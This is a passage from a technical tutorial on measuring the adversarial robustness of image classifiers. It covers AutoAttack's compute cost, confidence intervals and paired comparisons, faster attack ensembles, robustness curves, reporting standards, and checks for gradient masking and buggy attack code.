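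average cost = r · S + (1 − r) · B.

On the model with 0% robust accuracy every image is broken, so B is about 190. For the other model, 6,691 = 0.678 · S + 0.322 · 190, which gives S ≈ 9,780. The same calculation for all six CIFAR-10 models above 60% gives values between 9,760 and 9,790, with an average of about 9,770. With B = 190 and S = 9,770, the formula also fits weaker models that played no part in the estimate:

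| Robust accuracy | Recorded passes per image | Passes from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (CIFAR-10) | 192 | 190 |
| 27.7% (ImageNet) | 2,794 | 2,844 |
| 51.1% (CIFAR-10) | 5,073 | 5,085 |
| 67.8% (CIFAR-10) | 6,691 | 6,685 |

AutoAttack's settings account for most of both figures. An image that survives every attack goes through 19 gradient-based runs of 100 iterations, which need 1,900 backward passes and at least as many forward passes. Square Attack adds up to 5,000 forward passes, for a total of about 8,800. The rest are probably extra forward passes that check whether a new point causes an error. An image that breaks under the first attack needs about 200 passes, and one that the model misclassifies from the start needs almost none, so an average of 190 is plausible for a weak model.

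Robust models take the most passes to test because so many of their images survive. On the model with 67.8% robust accuracy, AutoAttack breaks nearly a third of the images but uses more than 99% of its passes on the rest. The choice of limit also affects the number of passes, because it changes how many images survive. One CIFAR-10 model took 7,006 passes per image under the ℓ2 limit, where 71.1% of images survived, and 1,324 under the ℓ1 limit, where 11.3% did.

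At 6,691 passes per image, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images takes about 67 million passes, compared with 10,000 for clean accuracy. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports 51.2 million forward and 12.9 million backward passes for AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model with 65.88% robust accuracy. That is 6,410 passes per image, close to the 6,501 the formula gives.

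Papers often report compute in different units. Some count attack steps or gradient evaluations, and each gradient evaluation takes one forward and one backward pass. Counting only gradient evaluations leaves out Square Attack, which computes no gradients but accounts for about half the passes on a surviving image. A combined count of passes is still an imprecise measure of running time, because a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass.

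### From passes to hours

Croce and colleagues timed AutoAttack on four models for the 2021 version of their paper. Each run used one Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017, so current hardware would be considerably faster.

| Dataset and norm | Network | Images | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 10,000 | 62.82% | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 10,000 | 78.80% | 15.1 hours |
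| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-34-10 | 10,000 | 28.84% | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 5,000 | 25.31% | 1.6 hours |

The first two rows use the same network design, so their times should be roughly proportional to the number of passes. The second run took 28% longer than the first, compared with the 25% the formula predicts. The first run averaged about 1,460 passes per second. At that speed, measuring clean accuracy on the same 10,000 images would take about seven seconds.

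The ImageNet run was short because the network is small, the attack succeeds on most of the images, and the leaderboard uses only 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. Croce and colleagues considered it infeasible to run compute-heavy attacks on all 50,000. They drew the 5,000 at random once and published the image identifiers, so every model on the leaderboard is tested on the same images.

### How many examples to test

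Suppose the test examples are a random sample of the inputs that matter, and the model would classify a share p of all such inputs correctly under attack. The robust accuracy measured on n examples then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value. The table shows this interval for a model that scores 67.8%, along with the cost of running AutoAttack on it.

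| Test examples | 95% interval | Model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.2 points | 0.67 million |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 points | 6.7 million |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points | 33 million |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | 67 million |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.09 points | 6.7 billion |

With 1,000 images, the true figure for this model under the same attack could plausibly be from about 65% to 71%. Halving that interval takes four times as many images.

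The formula fails when the share of images that survive is at or near 0% or 100%. If none of 1,000 images survives, it gives an interval of zero width, although a few in every thousand might survive in a larger sample. In this case, a common rule of thumb is to set the upper end of the 95% interval at 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 images.

If the goal is only to predict the score on a fixed benchmark, such as the full CIFAR-10 test set, a random 1,000 of its 10,000 images gives an interval of ±2.7 points. The interval is slightly narrower because the sample already contains a tenth of the benchmark. The sample has to be random because, if a file stores its images by class, the first 1,000 may come from only one or two classes.

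AutoAttack's results also vary by chance, because it uses random starting points and a random search. Croce and colleagues repeated each of the four runs above with four random seeds, and the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was at most 0.018 percentage points, or about two images in 10,000. Close agreement between repeated runs shows that the attack is stable on those images, but it gives almost no information about accuracy on new ones.

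The interval applies only to accuracy under the attack that the evaluator ran, and does not cover the error from weak attacks.

### Comparing two models on the same examples

An evaluator comparing the robustness of two models should attack both on the same examples. Some images are easy to attack on almost any model and others are hard, but this variation largely cancels out when both models share a test set. Only images on which the attack fools one model but not the other affect the comparison.

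Suppose AutoAttack gives the following results on 1,000 images:

| | Model B survives | Model B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A survives** | 643 | 35 |
| **Model A breaks** | 15 | 307 |

Model A scores 67.8% and model B 65.8%, a difference of 2.0 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of 1,000 images, the 95% interval for the difference would be ±4.1 points, and the evaluator could not say which model was better. For paired results, let b be the number of images that only A survives and c the number that only B survives. The interval is then

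±1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which here gives ±1.4 points. The same 2,000 attacks now provide reasonable evidence that A is better under this attack. To calculate this interval, the evaluator needs a record of what happened to each image, which published percentages don't provide.

Pairing helps less when the scores are very close. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the models in 13th and 14th place scored 59.64% and 59.53%, a difference of 11 images in 10,000. This difference would be statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 32 images, which is unlikely for two separately trained networks.

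If a second attack on the same model and images breaks an image that the first one missed, the robust accuracy measured with the first attack was too high for those images. A stronger attack can therefore show that an earlier result was wrong by a tenth of a point, but a difference that small between two models is no reason to prefer one over the other.

### A test on a million images

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran a test-set loop on a million images, a set they call CC1M. They started with Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web, and removed images without meaningful content, such as random icons, and placeholders for missing files. They then computed an outlier score for each remaining image and kept the million with scores closest to the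 median.

These pictures have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers could not measure robust accuracy. They instead measured "relative robustness", the share of images on which the attack fails to change the model's original answer. This is the "same answer as before" condition from the first section, and it counts a wrong answer as robust if the attack doesn't change it. They ran their own Probability Margin Attack (PMA) for 100 steps on the top five models of the ImageNet leaderboard. PMA is a form of PGD that raises the highest probability of any other class relative to the probability of the original answer.

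Relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on CC1M. The size of the test set does not explain this drop, although Xie and colleagues describe it as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. They also ran AutoAttack on a random sample of 10,000 CC1M images, and the five models scored between 16.3% and 17.6%. The sampling error at those scores is about ±0.7 points, so 10,000 images were enough to reveal the drop.

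The likelier cause is the kind of image. Many web pictures probably show nothing from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or several things at once, so the model's top two scores may be close enough for a small change to swap them. Such a picture may have no correct answer for the attack to overturn. The result is good evidence that these models' answers are unstable on ordinary web images, but it does not mean that their robust accuracy on clearly labelled photographs is below 19%.

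The million images were more useful for ranking the models. Under AutoAttack, the five models' scores were within 1.3 points of each other on the 10,000-image sample, close enough for chance to affect the order. With a million images, the confidence interval shrinks to about ±0.07 points.

Even a test set this large does not make up for a weak attack. On the full million images, PGD with the cross-entropy loss gave scores 3.56 to 11.86 points higher than PMA with the same number of steps. An evaluator who used only PGD would have overestimated the score by dozens of times the stated error.

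Xie and colleagues estimated that AutoAttack would take several months on all of CC1M, so they ran it on a sample. On one model, using an RTX 3090 graphics card, AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds (6.2 hours) and PMA took 718 seconds. If those times are for the 10,000-image sample, a million images would take AutoAttack about 26 days per model and PMA about 20 hours.

### Spending fewer passes

Attacking a random tenth of the test set takes a tenth of the compute and makes the confidence interval about three times as wide, but the attack is just as strong on each image. Shortening the attack makes the model look more robust. In a side experiment on how robustness varies between classes, Croce and colleagues used a short attack that ran Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss against three wrong classes for 20 iterations each. This takes about 120 passes per surviving image, and the results differed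 from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average.

Targeted Auto-PGD nearly matched the full AutoAttack set on the robust CIFAR-10 model in the previous section, and it uses about 1,800 of the 9,770 passes that a surviving image takes. Square Attack uses another 5,000, so leaving it out would roughly halve the number of passes and often leave the score unchanged. But Square Attack is the only attack in the set that works without gradients, and an evaluator needs such an attack for models like the one with a discontinuous output.

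Xie and colleagues compared PMA with AutoAttack on 29 leading models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Accuracy under PMA ranged from 0.03 points lower than under AutoAttack to 0.37 points higher, and PMA took about 3% of the time. Adding targeted Auto-PGD gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models in about a quarter of the time. The models were all adversarially trained and came from the leaderboard, which excludes models known to cause problems with gradients, so the comparison is weak evidence of how PMA would do on a model with misleading gradients.

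When 16 other attacks were added to PMA, one after another, on the ten CIFAR-10 models, the full set of 17 lowered robust accuracy on nine of them to between 0.07 and 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's result. On the tenth, which combines the outputs of more than one classifier, the difference was 0.99 points. Extra attacks usually gain little on models like these ten, but the evaluator cannot tell beforehand which model will be the exception.

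Almost all of AutoAttack's compute goes to images that survive, so giving up on them sooner saves the most compute. Adaptive Auto Attack, by Liu and colleagues, uses the margin loss to choose which images to drop. They first attacked five models for 2,000 iterations to see which images would eventually break. These images tended to have high losses early on, ranking in the top 60% after 100 iterations. As the attack continued, those that had not yet broken moved up into the top 5%.

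The attack works in rounds, each with a new starting point:

1. Attack every image for 25 iterations.
2. At the start of the next round, rank the images by loss and leave out the 10% with the lowest loss. Attack the others for 30 iterations.
3. Leave out another 10% in each later round and add five iterations per round, up to a maximum of 50.
4. Once the share left out reaches 90%, raise it more slowly, up to 97%.

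If the attack stops on an image before finding an adversarial example, that image counts as a survivor. This keeps the result a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the attack searched only briefly on some of these images.

Adaptive Auto Attack also adapts its starting points to the model. Before each search, it moves the image for a few steps to raise the model's scores for some classes and lower them for others. It chooses these directions at random in the first round. Liu and colleagues found that the directions that led to successful attacks differed from model to model, so later rounds favour those that worked in the first. In a test with 150 iterations per image, this lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on seven of 11 models, and by 0.4 to 2.5 points on the other four. Using the opposite directions made the attack weaker on all 11.

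Across 47 models, Adaptive Auto Attack used on average about a tenth as many forward passes as AutoAttack and less than a fifth as many backward passes. It gave a lower robust accuracy on every model, by about 0.1 points on average. The difference in passes was much smaller on four of the CIFAR-10 models, where AutoAttack used only 1.6 to 2.3 times as many in total as Adaptive Auto Attack. Plain PGD was a very weak attack on these four. On one of them, 100 iterations of PGD left 52.77% of images correctly classified, while AutoAttack left 1.35% and Adaptive Auto Attack 0.89%.

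*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, a method that automatically chooses which attacks to combine. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations that break the most additional training images per iteration. It stops when no addition helps or the budget runs out. Liu, Peng and Tang proved that the ensemble achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate that any combination of the candidate attacks could reach in the same number of iterations.

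The guarantee holds only for the model and images used to build the ensemble, so only experiments can show how well the ensemble works on other models. The researchers built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single CIFAR-10 model, and ran them on 45 leading models from the leaderboard. On all but one, the ensemble's result was no higher than those of AutoAttack and another automatically built ensemble. On 29, it was lower than any previously known result. The researchers measure computation in gradient evaluations, so their figures must be at least doubled to compare them with the pass counts above.

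The table sets the methods side by side. A negative number in the third column means that the method found more errors than AutoAttack.

| Method | Cost compared with AutoAttack on all images | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on 1,000 of 10,000 images | 10% | Equal on average, ±2.7 points at 67.8% | Wide interval |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, 3 × 20 iterations | About 120 passes per surviving image instead of 9,770 | Within 0.5 points on average | Short search and no gradient-free attack |
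| PMA, 100 steps | 3% of the time | −0.03 to +0.37 points | No gradient-free attack |
| PMA and targeted Auto-PGD | 25% of the time | −0.15 to −0.02 points | No gradient-free attack |
| Adaptive Auto Attack | About 10% of forward and 19% of backward passes | −0.1 points on average | Short search on hard images, smaller savings on some models |
| AutoAE | Reported in gradient evaluations | Equal or lower on 44 of 45 models | Depends on the model used to build the ensemble |

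For models with usable gradients, running a faster attack on every image is usually better than running AutoAttack on a small subset. On the CIFAR-10 model with 65.88% robust accuracy, Adaptive Auto Attack needed 6.7 million passes for all 10,000 images. With about the same number of passes, AutoAttack could test only 1,000 of them, and the confidence interval would be about three times as wide. For an unfamiliar kind of model, the evaluator can run the fast attack on the whole test set and AutoAttack on a random subset. If AutoAttack breaks many images in the subset that the fast attack missed, the fast result is unreliable.

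### Measuring the whole curve on a fixed budget

All these methods measure robust accuracy at one perturbation limit. The minimum-norm ensembles of Scionis and colleagues give the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, within a compute budget that the user sets in advance. The three ensembles have budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each larger ensemble continues the smaller one, so an evaluator can begin with 4,000 passes and add more later without repeating them.

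A minimum-norm attack keeps looking for a smaller change after its first success, so it needs as many passes on a weak model as on a robust one. At a single limit, using 4,000 passes per image is inefficient for a model that AutoAttack can break in 192. But to produce a curve, AutoAttack has to run again at every limit. By the formula above, running it at nine limits, chosen so that 10%, 20%, ..., 90% of images survive, would take about 45,000 passes per image, nearly four times the largest ensemble's budget.

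The researchers built the ensembles using 17 of the 30 models and kept the other 13 for testing. To score a curve, they used the measure that Cinà and colleagues had introduced for single attacks. For each image, they took the smallest change found by any attack in their pool, which gives the lowest curve that the pool can produce. Let ε₀ be the limit at which this combined curve reaches zero. The score of an attack or ensemble is

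(ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under its own curve) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the combined curve),

where ρ(0) is clean accuracy and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. A score of 100% means that the ensemble did as well as the whole pool.

The linear model in the first section illustrates the score. Its exact distances were 0.057, 0.171, 0.257 and 0.400, and the fifth example was misclassified before any attack, so its distance is 0. Clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 0.4, which gives a product of 0.32. The area under the exact curve is the average distance over all five examples, 0.177. An attack that always makes changes twice as large as necessary has distances of 0.114, 0.343, 0.514 and 0.800. With the last two cut off at 0.4, the area is 0.251. The attack's score is (0.32 − 0.251) / (0.32 − 0.177), or 48%.

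On the 13 test models, the average score rose with the budget:

| Norm | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes | Models on which 12,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 |

The average scores on the 13 test models were within 0.4 points of those on the 17 models used for construction, so the choice of attacks carried over well to new models. The comparison with AutoAttack is somewhat less reliable because the combined curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and the researchers estimated AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten measured points.

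At the standard ℓ∞ limit alone, AutoAttack stayed slightly ahead of the ensembles. The gap was largest on an ImageNet model, where robust accuracy was 32.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 33.7% under the ensembles with 4,000 passes and 33.1% with 12,000. At 12,000 passes, the largest budget, the net difference was nine images in 1,000. Scionis and colleagues point out that they optimised the ensembles for the whole curve, while AutoAttack concentrates on one limit.

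#### Rankings that change with the limit

A curve is useful because a model that leads at a small limit can fall behind at a larger one. On ImageNet, one model scored 53.9% under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ limit and another scored 45.2%, but the second did better at larger limits. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, a model trained for several norms scored 58.9% at the standard limit, compared with 71.1% for another model, but overtook it at larger limits.

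Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten limits. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Some of this movement is weak evidence about robustness, because at a very small limit the ranking is close to that by clean accuracy, and at a very large one almost every model scores near zero. With 1,000 images, models only a point or two apart can also swap places by chance.

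To rank models without choosing a limit, the researchers compare the areas under their curves. They divide each area by that of an imaginary model that matches the most robust real model on each image. The divisor is the same for all models, so this gives the same order as ranking them by the average smallest change the ensemble found. At the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10, two models tied for first with 67.8% and a third scored 66.5%. Over the whole curve, the third model came first with 87.7%, and the other two scored 83.8% and 83.7%.

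This ranking is not neutral either, because the average gives weight to large limits, some of which may be irrelevant to the application or big enough to change what an image shows. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show where along the curve a model is strong, and they advise users to consider which limits matter to them. If an application has a known limit, robust accuracy at that limit is the better basis for choosing a model.

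#### Rejecting a weaker model early

Because extra passes can only lower a measured curve, an evaluator can sometimes reject a new model before running the full test. Suppose an existing model has been through the 12,000-pass test, and the evaluator runs the 4,000-pass ensemble on the new model with the same images and norm. If the new model's curve is already below the existing model's at every point, the other 8,000 passes cannot change which model ranks higher.

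Scionis and colleagues rejected one CIFAR-10 model in an ℓ∞ example after 4,000 passes, a third of the budget. At the standard limit, it scored 36.0% by then, while the existing model still scored 66.7% after all 12,000 passes. If the two models' curves are close or cross, the evaluator runs the next 4,000 passes.

The early result shows which model would score higher after the full test on those images. It does not prove which is more robust, because a stronger attack might still find many errors in the existing model. This is unlikely when two ordinary adversarially trained models differ by 30 points, but it is a serious possibility when the gap is one point or when a model's gradients may be misleading.

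### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the run, judge its precision and compare it with others. This takes the following information:

- **The model:** the exact weights, the input resolution and the preprocessing. ImageNet models differ in how they resize and crop images, which changes the inputs that an attack can reach.
- **The software:** the versions of the attack code and the main libraries. Croce and colleagues found that a change of library version alone could shift clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, or eight images in 5,000.
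- **The examples:** the dataset, the number of examples, how the evaluator selected them, and their identifiers if they are a subset.
- **The definition of success:** the norm, the limit, the valid input range, and whether the attack had to cause a wrong answer or merely a different one. If the report gives an attack success rate, it also needs the denominator.
- **The attack:** the loss, the number of iterations and restarts, the target classes and the random seeds. If the attack gives up on hard images, the report should give the rule.
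- **The results:** clean accuracy, robust accuracy with its 95% interval and, for a minimum-norm attack, the whole curve. A file with the outcome for each example lets others make paired comparisons.
- **The cost:** forward and backward passes as separate totals, along with the hardware and the running time.

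## Checking whether the model is robust or the attack failed

A larger test set reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for an attack that fails for the same reason on every image. The confidence interval assumes that the images are independent draws, but the attacks all use the same model, loss, step size and code, so a single fault can make thousands of breakable images wrongly count as survivors.

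*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports such a fault in the published test of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues. The network had batch normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values using statistics gathered during training. The test code did not freeze those statistics, so the model's behaviour changed while the attack was running. The published robust accuracy was 60.15%. With the statistics frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, it was 1% or less. A score of 60.15% on 10,000 images has a 95% interval of about ±1 point, and testing on a million images would have narrowed that interval without correcting the score.

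### Faults that affect every image

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner traced it to three types of defence, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines.

In some defences the gradients vanish or explode. These defences often run a network many times, feeding each output back in as input, which amounts to one extremely deep network. Rounding can also reduce the gradients of very confident models to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in undefended networks that classify ballot images. The networks often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem.

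Other defences include an operation without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression or rounding pixel values to a few levels, so the gradient is missing, zero or wrong. Defences with a random component give a different gradient on every run, so an attack step that helps on one run may not help on the next.

The attack can also fail because of its settings, usually a bad step size or too few steps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) mentions two defences whose developers tested them with only seven and ten steps of PGD.

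### Faulty attack code

Some attack code returns the last point of the search instead of the best one. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most used Python attack libraries.

*AttackBench* (2024) benchmarks attacks instead of models. Cinà and colleagues summarise its results for 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The benchmark gives every attack the same budget of forward and backward passes. It keeps the best adversarial example from the whole run, which removes the last-point bug. It then scores each attack's accuracy curve using optimality, the measure described in the previous section, and averages the scores over the models.

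Auto-PGD, the PGD variant from the first section, was among the best attacks in its original code and in the AdvLib library, but its score dropped to 26% in the ART library. Some other implementations crashed because of label-indexing bugs or starting-point problems.

An evaluator can guard against such faults by first running the code on a public model whose robust accuracy is well tested. If the result is several points too high, the code or its settings need fixing. A high optimality score is evidence that an implementation works, but it does not guarantee that the attack suits a new model. The score is relative to the other attacks in the benchmark, so an attack can reach 100% even if a better one outside the benchmark would find much smaller changes.

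### Hiding a weakness by rescaling the scores

Croce and Hein demonstrated gradient masking by rescaling a model's scores, or logits. They took a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change the model's answers or its true robust accuracy. They then ran 100 iterations of PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images.

With the original scores, almost every entry in the gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores was enough to give a much lower and more accurate estimate of the model's accuracy under attack. In the comparison of losses above, the same model kept nearly all its clean accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

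In a two-class model, if the correct class scores 200 more than the wrong one, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the tiny gradient from exact arithmetic would still give it a direction, but a gradient of zero leaves the image unchanged. Dividing the scores by 100 reduces the difference to 2, which gives the wrong class a probability of 12%, and the attack works normally.

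Atzmon and colleagues had published a robust accuracy of 43.17%, so their test had largely avoided the problem. Many other developers ran into it because they were less careful or less lucky.

### Published defences that failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven of them. According to Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

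Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented 13 defences from leading conferences, although the developers of these defences had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that all 13 appeared after Carlini and colleagues published their checklist of common mistakes. Carlini and colleagues warn in the checklist that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete test.

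Croce and Hein made the broadest count when they introduced AutoAttack and ran it on 49 models without random components. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for eight. The table shows defences by Pang, Taghanaki, Mustafa, and Wang and Zhang, with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

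| Defence | Dataset | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | MNIST | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |
| Wang and Zhang | CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |

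Pang and colleagues also offered a version of their defence that uses adversarial training. It kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, which suggests that adversarial training supplied most of its robustness. The 49 models are not a random sample of published defences, because several research groups did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model or code.

### Checks with the same attack

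An evaluator can begin with checks that need no new attack.

The first check is to plot the loss at every iteration, on average and for a few individual images. In a working attack, the loss usually rises quickly and then levels off. If it is flat from the start, the gradient is probably zero. If it jumps up and down, the model may be random or discontinuous, or the steps may be too long. If it is still rising at the end, the attack needs more iterations. A smooth curve that levels off is only weak evidence that the attack worked, since PGD can level off well below the highest possible loss.

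The next check is to raise ε in stages until accuracy reaches 0%. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, so if measured accuracy rises, the attack has missed adversarial examples. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports such irregular results for Auto-PGD on one network. At ε = 1 the attacker can turn any image into any other, so if the model still classifies some images correctly under attack, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist.

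Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks (ε = 1) on ten images for each of six published robust models. At least two of the ten images survived on every model, and the researchers called all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion is too strong, because an attack can get stuck on the way to a very different image and still search a small region well. One of the six was the robust CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, on which all four parts of AutoAttack gave fairly similar results. Surviving images at ε = 1 are a reason to investigate, but they do not show how far the robust accuracy measured at 8/255 is from the true value.

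The evaluator then increases the number of steps and restarts, for example tenfold. If accuracy falls, the first attack was too short. One defence, an ensemble of networks, had a robust accuracy of 48% under ten steps of PGD, but Pintor and colleagues reduced it to 0% with 100 steps.

Even if robust accuracy stays stable when the attack is given more steps, the attack may still have failed. *MemLoss* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, reports that extra steps and restarts lowered robust accuracy only slightly, and takes this as a sign that the gradients are sound. The result does suggest that the attack was long enough, but extra steps don't change the input if the gradient is zero. The paper's tests with AutoAttack are better evidence because they include an attack that needs no gradients.

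### Checks with other attacks

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should not find more errors than a white-box one. If it does, the white-box attack has failed on some images, often because of gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives an example in which a neural network compresses and reconstructs each image before classification. PGD with the model's true gradients left 78.84% of images correctly classified, while a black-box version left 48.76%.

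It is also worth testing the model on adversarial examples made by attacking a similar model with usable gradients, such as the same network without its defence. If these examples fool the model on images where the direct attack failed, the direct attack was too weak. If they don't, the model may still be vulnerable, because adversarial examples made on one model often fail on another. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that used JPEG compression. Examples made on the undefended network left the defended network with a robust accuracy between 51% and 74%, depending on the attack, while a direct attack with a suitable gradient left 1%.

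AutoAttack makes one such comparison automatically and prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of the model with a discontinuous output, discussed earlier, by Xiao and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues had published a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it further, to 7.40%. An evaluator who sees the warning should treat AutoAttack's figure as too high and design an attack for the model.

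The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because, as Pintor and colleagues note, Square Attack may also fail to find the errors.

### Six automatic indicators

Pintor and colleagues turned the common faults into six indicators that a program can compute from the attack's own records.

| Fault | The indicator triggers if | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Approximate the faulty step |
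| Unstable loss | The loss differs by an average of at least 10% at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over many random points |
| Discarded success | An earlier point fooled the model but the last one does not | Return the best point |
| Unfinished search | The last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more iterations or another step size |
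| Poor substitute | The example fools the substitute model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Dead end | An attack with no limit fails | Change the loss |

The evaluator performs the first two checks on about ten images before the full run, because running an attack with useless gradients wastes computing time. The evaluator performs the next three after the run and repeats the attack on the images that trigger them. The last check is for attacks that still fail when none of the others has triggered.

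The researchers tried this on seven defences with 100 test images each. The final column gives robust accuracy after they had applied the remedies.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, which makes the model very confident | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
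| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of several networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression and an extra layer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, another detector | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Cross-entropy failed completely on the distilled model, and DLR failed on the first detector, so neither loss is reliable on its own. Two indicators still triggered on the discontinuous network after the remedies, so even 9% was probably too high. No indicators triggered on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, both of which the researchers had attacked properly. They warn that the absence of a trigger rules out only the known faults.

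### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack on a model that is certain to have an adversarial example. For each test image x, their procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation limit around x, and at least one point on its edge, at distance ε.
2. Keep every layer of the model except the last. Train a new last layer that puts x and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
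3. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from x. Each edge point is an adversarial example within the limit, so a strong enough attack should find one.
4. For comparison, try about as many random points as the attack tried.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images and does much better than random search. If random search also does well, the test is too easy, and the evaluator can make it harder by adding inner points or moving the class boundary closer to the edge points. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, PGD and Auto-PGD did worse as the test became harder, while FAB succeeded every time. The results on the real defence matched this, with robust accuracy of 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB.

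The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences. The attack on the defence by Sarkar and colleagues found the planted error in only 4% of cases, which led Zimmermann and colleagues to the batch normalisation fault. The defence by Yang and colleagues used a detector to reject suspicious inputs, but the original attack ignored the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

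In one of the two cases the test missed, the attack pushed each image away from the class the model predicted, rather than from the correct class. On images the model already got wrong, this sometimes corrected the mistake. The two-class model always classifies x correctly, so the test could not detect this error. In the other case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

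All 13 evaluations were flawed, so the result shows how well the test detects weak attacks but gives less evidence about false alarms. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also failed the test. An attack that fails the test could be better, but any adversarial examples it has already found are still valid.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack takes every component of the defence into account. Two techniques deal with many of the usual obstacles.

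Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles steps without a useful derivative. The attack runs the real step on the forward pass and replaces it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. JPEG compression, for example, returns nearly the same image, so the backward pass can treat it as if it returned the image unchanged. The strength of the attack depends on how good the approximation is. Against the compression defence in *Keep It Real*, one version of BPDA left 10.94% of images correctly classified, while a version that used a neural network called a U-Net as the approximation left 0.98%.

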